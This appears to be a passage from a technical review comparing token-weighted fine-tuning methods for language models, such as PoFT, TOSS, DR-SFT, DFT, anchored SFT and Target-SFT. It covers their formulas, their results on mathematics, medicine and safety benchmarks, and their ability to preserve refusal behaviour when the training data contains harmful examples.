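| Model and task | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, constrained | Harmful, SFT | Harmful, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
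| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 81.7 | 56.0 | 94.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AG News | 89.9 | 89.3 | 95.0 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 75.6 | 77.6 | 87.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8K | 46.4 | 43.7 | 77.0 | 34.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.6 | 86.0 | 42.5 |

(AG News is a task of sorting news stories by topic.) Qwen had solved 56.6 per cent of GSM8K before fine-tuning, so with the constraint it learned nothing from the task data, yet it still became unsafe. On two other models the constraint improved accuracy. The results also depend on the safety test. For Qwen trained on GSM8K, the harmful rate on a different set of requests, StrongREJECT, fell from 71.3 to 10.9 per cent, which looks like a success. Wang and colleagues list no warm-up among their training settings and used a batch size of 2, where Qi and colleagues used 64, so the original settings of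 β may have been a poor fit.

Wang and colleagues' own method, PACT, adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss to keep the probabilities of about 50 tokens typical of refusals, such as "cannot", close to the aligned model's. With Qwen on GSM8K, it reached 80.9 per cent accuracy and a HarmBench rate of 29.5.

An aligned model is a less reliable reference in the middle of a harmful response than at the beginning, because its tendency to refuse weakens when it reads a harmful request together with the start of a compliant answer. Mixing in the predictions the model makes without seeing the request reduced PACT's HarmBench rate on AG News from 51.5 to 10.5 per cent.

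An and colleagues criticise the constraint for relying on fixed token positions. They tested it on data with harmful material inside otherwise useful examples, where the harmful material could appear after the first five tokens. When the useful part came from Samsum, Llama-2's harmful-response rate was 74.7 per cent with the constraint and 77.2 per cent with SFT. For Gemma-3-4B-IT, the only model they trained with warm-up, the rates were 82.7 and 90.0 per cent. The constraint helped Llama-2 more when the useful part came from GSM8K, lowering the rate from 42.2 per cent with SFT to 20.3 per cent.

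### Finding unsafe tokens with two references

Token-level data selection for safe fine-tuning (TOSS), which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* in March 2026, looks for unsafe tokens wherever they occur. It needs two reference models, both trained from the aligned starting model. One becomes a safety-degraded model through training on harmful examples, and the other a utility-oriented model through training on good examples of the intended task. The score of a token is the utility-oriented model's loss on it minus the safety-degraded model's loss:

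S = log p_degraded(yₜ | …) − log p_utility(yₜ | …).

If the degraded model gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the utility-oriented model gives it 0.01, the token scores log 20, or about 3.0. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset by this score, removes the top 10 per cent from the loss, and trains on the rest with equal weight. The removed tokens stay in the text as context for later tokens. This is hard token-level filtering, and it does not use the target model's own probabilities.

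Li and colleagues trained on 90,000 ordinary demonstrations and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of a model trained by SFT on the whole dataset, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no difference. SEAL is an earlier method that removes whole examples.

| What the method removes | Llama-3-8B: HEx-PHI | Llama-3-8B: ordinary tasks | Llama-2-7B: HEx-PHI | Llama-2-7B: ordinary tasks |
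|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 65.0 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| Whole examples (SEAL) | 68.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| High-scoring tokens (TOSS) | 87.5 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 57.3 |

TOSS did better than SEAL on both safety and usefulness. It also did much better on safety than a variant that averaged the TOSS scores over each response and dropped whole examples. This suggests that averaging hides useful information when only a small part of a response is harmful, which is also a concern for PoFT.

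The models are less safe than the win rates suggest. Removing random tokens won 65.0 per cent of comparisons for Llama-3 on HEx-PHI, so part of the margin there may have little to do with the scores. In a separate test with a category of harm that the degraded model had not seen in training, TOSS won 90.8 per cent of comparisons on HEx-PHI, but its harmful-response rate was still 53.0 per cent, down from 87.6 per cent with SFT. Li and colleagues did not compare TOSS with the constrained objective.

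The results depend heavily on the quality of the degraded model. When Li and colleagues trained it on 1,000 harmful examples instead of 1,300, Llama-2's win rate on HEx-PHI fell from about 70 to 56 per cent. With 500 examples it was 43.8 per cent, worse than plain SFT. An extended version, TOSS-Pro, adds the examples with the highest-scoring tokens to the degraded model's training data and repeats the process. After two rounds, the win rate was about 74 per cent for all three initial training set sizes.

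An and colleagues combine two references with soft weights in Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT). They use the aligned starting model and a safety-degraded copy, and their loss keeps the log-sigmoid form with a single β for all positions. They set β to 0.001, which makes the sigmoid almost constant at one half. The weight on a token is then very nearly

min( 1, 2a / (a + d) ),

where a is the aligned model's probability and d the degraded model's. If a is 0.01 and d is 0.19, the weight is 0.1, and it stays there throughout training. In effect, the target model drops out of the comparison that Qi and colleagues had built around it.

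When GSM8K examples contained harmful material, DR-SFT reduced Llama-2's harmful-response rate to 1.3 per cent, compared with 20.3 per cent under the constrained objective. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 38.1 per cent compared with 37.4. With Samsum, the harmful-response rate was still 48.7 per cent. An and colleagues warn that the contrast between the references may be too weak for kinds of harm missing from the degraded model's training data. Developers who use DR-SFT or TOSS must therefore collect examples of the harm they expect, which the constrained objective does not require.

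## Weights built from other signals

PoFT needs an aligned model to score the demonstrations, and TOSS and DR-SFT need another model trained on harmful examples. Several other methods either use no second model or use far more of its output than one score per response. They differ most in how they treat tokens to which the target model assigns low probability. Such a token may be an error or something the model should learn.

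### The target model's own probability

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the target model already gives it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrive at this weight by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a response y, receives a reward r, and moves its parameters along r ∇ log p(y | x). The SFT gradient takes the same form if the demonstration earns a reward of 1 / p(y | x) and every other response earns nothing. A demonstration with a probability of 0.001 then has an implied reward of 1,000, which Wu and colleagues blame for unstable training and overfitting. Multiplying by p(y | x) brings the reward back to 1. The probability of a whole response is too small to use in practice, so they make the correction token by token:

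L = −Σ sg(pₜ) log pₜ.

Here pₜ is the target model's probability for the demonstrated token at position t, and sg (stop-gradient) means the factor is held constant during differentiation. The loss gradient for one token is −pₜ ∇ log pₜ, which equals −∇pₜ. DFT therefore maximizes the probability of each token, whereas SFT maximizes the log probability.

The derivation makes SFT look less stable than it is. The model would write a demonstration with a reward of 1,000 only once in 1,000 attempts, which exactly offsets the reward. SFT also trains on the demonstration directly instead of waiting for it to be sampled, and its gradient on a token's raw score (logit) is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. Whether the weight is useful has to be tested by experiment.

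DFT's weight rises with the target model's likelihood, while PoFT's falls. The table compares them for a one-token response that a single reference model gives a probability of 0.5. The pull is the weight times 1 − p.

| Target's probability | DFT weight | PoFT weight | Pull, SFT | Pull, DFT | Pull, PoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
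| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

If SFT raised the token's log-probability at a steady rate, its probability would take 25 times as long to rise from 0.01 to 0.50 with DFT, and 1.25 times as long with PoFT. The rise from 0.50 to 0.95 would take 1.5 times as long with DFT and 2.4 times as long with PoFT.

DFT can thus keep out noise from the first step, which PoFT can't. In the earlier example of a clean and a noisy demonstration, the typical starting probabilities per token were 0.37 and 0.02, which are roughly the weights DFT would give them. PoFT's starting weights were 0.57 and 0.45. But DFT uses no reference model, so a correct fact that the model being trained hasn't learned gets the same tiny weight as a scrambled word. Wu and colleagues note that this is the reverse of focal loss, which favours poorly predicted examples, and defend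 the choice by arguing that memorisation is now a bigger problem than underfitting for large models.

### Strong and weak starting points

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested where this approach helps. It compared SFT to training with the loss 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT, on three kinds of task. The puzzles in the last row require the model to read large letters made of keyboard characters.

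| Task and model | Mean probability of the training tokens beforehand | Before training | SFT | Own-probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

Own-probability weighting beat SFT on all four models trained on mathematics. In medicine the two methods were close, with SFT slightly ahead on three of the four models. On the puzzles, own-probability weighting lowered the similarity between Qwen2.5-7B's answers and the correct ones from 44.9 before training to 10.2, on a scale of 100, while SFT raised it to 82.5. The correct tokens had a mean probability of 0.01, so nearly all of them had a weight close to zero, and the few that already had a high probability dominated the training.

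Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on general instructions, which is closer to PoFT's setting. An automatic judge preferred the SFT version of the smallest model and the own-probability version of the largest. They advise measuring the mean probability of the data under the base model before choosing a loss, which takes one forward pass over the dataset.

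The smooth shape of the weight seems to matter little. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.16 on mathematics when trained with ordinary cross-entropy that ignored every token with a probability below 0.2, slightly more than with the DFT weight. In another test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did better when trained on only the 10% of tokens it had given the highest probability at the start than with SFT on all of them. The model had little left to learn from those tokens, so it is doubtful that the gain comes from learning the demonstrations better.

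### Sharper or better

Part of the gain may come from making the model more deterministic. Wu and colleagues score each model by its average accuracy over 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, where sampling often picks a less likely token. DFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.92 to 31.58, while SFT raised it to 18.01. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step is much less likely to lose accuracy to unlucky samples, even if it is no better at mathematics.

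Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, found that the randomness of a DFT model's output falls almost to zero in training. They also tested the models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and recorded how often at least one of eight sampled answers was right. The table gives their results on MATH-500 for SFT, DFT and their own method, InfoSFT:

| Model | Greedy: SFT / DFT / InfoSFT | One of eight: SFT / DFT / InfoSFT |
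|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61.6 / 59.2 / 66.2 | 81.1 / 77.0 / 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 / 65.4 / 69.7 | 84.4 / 83.2 / 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.0 / 15.5 / 27.8 | 57.4 / 29.6 / 58.8 |

SFT beats DFT on two of the three models with greedy decoding, so much of DFT's large lead on sampled answers looks like sharpening. Sharpening doesn't explain all of it, since DFT keeps a 12-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The loss of variety could still be a problem for a developer who plans reinforcement learning afterwards, because that stage needs some correct answers among the model's attempts.

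A model that is strong in a subject can also be trained on data in an unfamiliar format. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which open and close with special markers. On a set of contest problems, SFT raised the model's accuracy from 43.7 to 52.4 per cent in two epochs, while DFT lowered it to 38.1. They attribute this to the markers and other tokens of the new format, which the model found so improbable that DFT hardly trained on them. Xie and colleagues report a similar result on a smaller set of traces from the same collection, OpenR1, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.55 with SFT and 32.20 with own-probability weighting. But two smaller models in the same test did much better with own-probability weighting than with SFT, so the subject and dataset alone don't determine which method works better.

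InfoSFT's weight starts from a comparison close to PoFT's. Sabbaghi and colleagues ask which weight brings the model closest to the population of expert answers, for a given amount of movement away from its starting point. The answer is

w = p · [logit(e) − logit(p)], where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)),

and e is the probability that the expert who wrote the demonstrations would give the token. A token deserves a positive weight only if the expert finds it more probable than the model does. PoFT also compares the target model with another source, although its weight never becomes negative, and it stays high for very improbable tokens where this one shrinks towards zero. The derivation doesn't vindicate PoFT, however, because e belongs to whoever wrote the data. If the demonstrations are bad, the ideal weight teaches the model to be bad in the same proportions.

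Nobody knows e for a real dataset, so InfoSFT replaces it with 0.93 for every token and sets negative weights to zero. The weight is then largest for tokens with a probability near 0.57. InfoSFT beat SFT on all three models with this constant, which shows that weighting can improve on SFT without a quality signal from a second model. This result also makes it more important to test PoFT with a constant reference score, which has not been done.

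### Drift and the KL anchor

Own-probability weighting feeds on itself. A token that gains probability also gains weight, so it gains probability faster, and the tokens left behind count for less and less. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that a model trained this way can move a long way from its starting point while learning from a shrinking part of the data. Their remedy, anchored SFT, adds a penalty for moving:

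L = L_DFT + λ · KL(base ‖ target).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' full next-token distributions at each position, and it grows when the target model assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under the frozen base model. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.05 in their main runs.

They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical multiple-choice questions and averaged its accuracy over three medical tests:

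| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.38 |
| SFT | 33.37 |
| SFT with the KL penalty | 30.95 |
| DFT | 29.19 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.03 |

Neither the DFT weight nor the penalty helped alone, but together they added almost 11 points. The size of that gain is somewhat uncertain. A second table in the same paper lists DFT at 25.97 on what appears to be the same test. With 100,000 questions, DFT overtook SFT (38.06 against 35.71) and came within 2 points of anchored SFT. On mathematics, anchored SFT beat DFT with 10,000 and 100,000 demonstrations but not with 30,000.

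The anchor also raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time by 24 per cent, because the frozen model has to stay in memory to supply its distributions. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters needs 41 gigabytes and scored 39.45. PoFT avoids this overhead because it needs only one stored number per demonstration. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) limits drift in another way, by cutting off a token's gradient once its probability has risen more than 28 per cent above its value in a recent copy of the model.

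In August 2026, the company Writer used anchored SFT to turn GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, into Palmyra x6, a commercial agent that works with software tools (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026, *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*). Writer tried twelve combinations of loss, data and settings on an earlier base model and chose an anchor weight of 0.1, a single epoch and a very low learning rate. The report doesn't give scores for plain SFT alongside those for anchored SFT, so it is evidence that anchored SFT works at this scale, but not that it works better than plain SFT.

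Their anchor also differs from the published one in a way that could matter. Du and colleagues estimate the penalty from the demonstrated token alone, as a/p − 1 − log(a/p), where a is the frozen model's probability for it. Differentiating their loss gives the token a total weight of

p + 0.1 · (a/p − 1).

For a token that starts at a probability of 0.01, this weight reaches zero when p is about 0.011, and the loss on that token then stops pushing its probability up. Any token that starts below 0.025 meets such a barrier, unless training on other tokens raises its probability past it. The full KL penalty has no such barrier, since it pushes against an improbable token only in proportion to its probability. The barrier probably did little harm in Du and colleagues' work, because they generated trajectories to resemble what the model would write itself. On data with an unfamiliar format, it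 could stop the model from learning the format at all.

The anchor was also meant to preserve the base model's refusals. On a test of adversarial requests, Palmyra x6 without its system message scored 55.4 for safety, while its base model, GLM-5.2, scored 58.4. The loss is small, but the low learning rate and single epoch could explain that just as well as the anchor could.

Importance-weighted SFT, which Chongli Qin and Jost Tobias Springenberg proposed in 2025, provides the theory behind the anchored method. It multiplies the loss on a response by q(y) / π(y), where π is the distribution that produced the demonstrations and q is another distribution that the developer chooses. With a well-chosen q, the loss approximates the reinforcement-learning objective more closely. The whole-response version of DFT is the case where this ratio is proportional to the target model's own probability.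 In Zhu and colleagues' tests, importance-weighted SFT scored 33.04 on the medical questions, no better than SFT, and took 8.3 hours, compared with half an hour for SFT.

### Excess loss

A reference model can also show which tokens are worth learning if one measures what it has learned that the base model has not. *Token Cleaning* scores each token by the base model's excess loss,

S = log p_ref(yₜ | …) − log p_base(yₜ | …),

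and trains only on the tokens with the highest scores, usually the top 60 per cent. If the base model gives a token 0.05 and the reference gives it 0.40, the score is log 8, or 2.1. A common word that goes from 0.98 to 0.99 scores 0.01, and a random string that both models consider hopeless scores about zero. Ranking by this score therefore tends to drop both what the model already knows and what nobody could predict.

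PoFT's weight contains nearly the same quantity as the *Token Cleaning* score. At the first training step the target model is the base model, so if the target and reference models share a tokenizer, τ is the sigmoid of the mean excess loss over the response. Fixed-model cleaning computes its scores only once, whereas τ falls as the target model learns. If both models assign a response similarly low likelihood, PoFT gives it a weight near 0.5 at the start, while *Token Cleaning* would probably discard most of its tokens.

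The reference in these experiments is the base model itself after SFT on 10,000 demonstrations, which an automatic rating had picked as the best of 50,000. In the self-updating version, the developer splits the data into five parts and trains on the first in full. The resulting model scores the second part, trains on the tokens it keeps, and then scores the third part, and so on. The last reference is the finished model. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

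| Base model | SFT on all tokens | Random 60% of tokens | Fixed reference | Self-updating reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.87 | 49.43 | 51.98 | 53.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.70 | 56.57 | 58.90 | 59.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 54.12 | 53.64 | 55.20 | 55.00 |

The gains are uneven. For Llama-3.2-3B with the self-updating reference, two thirds of the total gain came from TruthfulQA and TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. The self-updating version also magnifies its first reference's strengths and weaknesses. Over four rounds, the 3B model's TruthfulQA score rose from 45.5 to 51.1, while its MMLU score fell from 57.3 to 56.2.

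One ablation is directly relevant to PoFT because it replaced the lightly tuned 3B reference with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model that was already aligned. The cleaned data then produced worse results on three of the four reported tests, with the TydiQA score dropping from 52.6 to 39.2. That drop isn't surprising, since the 8B model is poor at TydiQA. But results also fell slightly on MMLU and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the 8B model is far better than the lightly tuned one. The suggested explanation is that a generally stronger model may still know this kind of data less well. Fan and colleagues' results with three reference models also gave little support for choosing the strongest.

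Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, drop the separate reference altogether. Training one takes time, a stronger model with the same tokenizer may not exist, and the result depends heavily on which reference the developer picks. They use the target model's own progress instead:

R = log p_now(yₜ | …) − log p_past(yₜ | …),

where the past model is the starting checkpoint or a running average of later ones. Training keeps the tokens with the largest gains, on the theory that noise is hard to learn and familiar tokens have nothing to gain. The constrained objective for preserving safety training compares the same two models, but it lowers the weight of a token whose probability has risen.

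The theory holds only while the model hasn't started to memorise. Once it has learned a wrong answer by heart, that answer's tokens show a large gain and ssToken gives them priority, whereas PoFT would reduce their weight. A second weakness is that the two models are identical at the start, so the first selections are close to random. Qin and colleagues partly make up for this with a second signal, the share of attention that a response token pays to the prompt in one of the model's deeper layers. Each signal counts for half of the final score. They reran the earlier method on their own version of the data and averaged ten benchmarks:

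| Base model | SFT on all tokens | *Token Cleaning* | ssToken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.35 | 51.87 | 52.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.49 | 59.14 | 59.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.73 | 58.83 | 60.48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.50 | 64.87 | 65.84 |

*Token Cleaning* kept its advantage over plain SFT on the Llama models but lost to it on Qwen2.5-7B, so a gain on Llama may not carry over to other model families. ssToken scored highest on every model tested, though it led *Token Cleaning* by only 0.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

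### A teacher's full distribution

Everything so far adjusts how strongly the model imitates the demonstrated token, apart from the KL anchor, which also says something about the other tokens. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues built a general account of SFT losses around this distinction. They describe any such loss by the distribution it pulls the model towards at each position:

Q = γ · (demonstrated token) + (1 − γ) · (alternatives).

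The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the trust placed in the demonstration. The alternatives form a full distribution over next tokens. For a given loss, Q assigns each token the model's current probability minus the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score.

When cross-entropy is multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, Q is the mixture described earlier, where γ is the weight and the alternatives are the model's current prediction. A low weight therefore weakens imitation without adding another target to learn from.

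Xie and colleagues prove this for weights on single tokens and do not discuss PoFT, but the result seems to extend to PoFT easily. PoFT's gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times τ, and τ is the same for every token of a response, so each position has a Q with γ = τ. The table compares the methods, and its row for PoFT is an inference.

| Method | Trust in the demonstrated token | Where the rest of the probability goes |
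|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | Nowhere |
| DFT | p | The model's current prediction |
| PoFT | τ, the same for the whole response | The model's current prediction |
| Anchored SFT | p / (p + λ) | The base model's prediction |
| Distillation | A constant | A teacher model's prediction |
| Target-SFT | p | A blend of the model's and the teacher's predictions |

(In anchored SFT, the total strength of the pull, p + λ, also varies from token to token.)

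Distillation trains a model to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, usually together with some ordinary SFT. Target-SFT, Xie and colleagues' own method, relies on the teacher only where the target model finds the demonstrated token improbable. Its alternatives are proportional to

(model's probability)^(1−η) · (teacher's probability)^η,

where η runs from 0, which ignores the teacher, to 1, which uses the teacher alone.

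The faulty demonstration "Sydney" shows the difference. As before, suppose the target model gives "Sydney" 0.10 and "Canberra" 0.60, and the aligned model gives "Sydney" 0.025. Suppose also that the aligned model gives "Canberra" 0.90. Q then gives "Canberra", the correct answer, a probability of 0 under SFT, 0.48 under PoFT, 0.54 under DFT and 0.81 under Target-SFT with η = 1. Only Target-SFT gives "Canberra" more than its current 0.60. PoFT uses the same aligned model, but not the 0.90 it gives "Canberra".

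To provide this extra information, the teacher must share the target model's tokenizer, which would rule out Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a teacher for Mistral-7B, though it worked well as a PoFT reference. Xie and colleagues store the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at every position, or 19,200 probabilities for a response of 300 tokens, whereas PoFT stores one number for the whole response. A teacher's errors can also do more damage than errors in a reference score, because the teacher's errors enter the training target, as they do when a model rewrites the responses.

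In their experiments the teacher was an instruction-tuned model, in most cases the aligned counterpart of the model in training. These are five of the ten settings:

| Model and data | Before training | SFT | Own-probability weighting | Distillation | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 14.92 | 16.72 | 32.94 | 30.83 | 38.05 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, OpenR1 | 14.26 | 18.31 | 31.23 | 24.99 | 31.41 |
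| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1 | 15.76 | 40.55 | 32.20 | 47.36 | 49.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 22.55 | 47.41 | 38.60 | 41.86 | 47.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 48.48 | 40.36 | 47.42 | 50.18 | 52.72 |

Target-SFT came first in all ten settings, while the runner-up varied. This consistency is the best reason to use it, because a developer can't easily know in advance whether SFT, own-probability weighting or distillation will suit the data. Its margin over the best alternative ranged from 0.2 to 5.1 points, with the largest in the first row.

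Xie and colleagues tried three values of η, and even the worst gave 34.30 in the first row, more than any other method. Replacing the changing trust p with a constant made the results worse, so the benefit doesn't come from the teacher alone. But the teacher adds knowledge from its own training that SFT and DFT don't use, so distillation is the fairer comparison.

Small differences in this table mean little. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same medical data, own-probability weighting trailed SFT by 1.3 points, compared with 8.8 here. Since two groups' results for one method can differ that much, a 0.3-point margin between two other methods is no reason to prefer either.

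### Comparisons with PoFT

Fan and colleagues compared PoFT with SFT, with three filters that delete demonstrations, and with SFT on responses rewritten by the reference models. Their paper predates DFT, *Token Cleaning* and Target-SFT, and none of the later experiments described here includes PoFT. Nobody appears to have compared PoFT with own-probability weighting, selection by excess loss, or distillation from the same aligned model.

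The published gains of DFT and PoFT aren't directly comparable. DFT's 13-point gain over SFT was measured on Qwen models' sampled answers to mathematics problems. PoFT's 1.6-point gain on OpenHermes was measured with Mistral-7B on a leaderboard where five of the six tests compare the likelihoods of fixed options. The main experiments on DFT and Target-SFT also add no known errors to the data, so they don't test how those methods handle flawed data, the problem for which Fan and colleagues designed PoFT.

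The formulas suggest that in a direct comparison on mathematics with a strong base model, PoFT would probably gain less than DFT, because one weight per response can't downweight individual improbable tokens inside a good solution. On unfamiliar puzzles, PoFT should do better than DFT. If the reference models assign the correct answers probabilities as low as the target model does, every τ starts near 0.5, Adam cancels most of this common factor, and PoFT trains much like SFT. SFT learned the puzzles, while weighting by the model's own probabilities scored zero.

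Such a test would take little compute. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version share a tokenizer, so the aligned model could serve as PoFT's reference and as the teacher for both distillation and Target-SFT. Running all three methods on one dataset, with and without injected errors, would show how much of the aligned model's information a single likelihood score captures.
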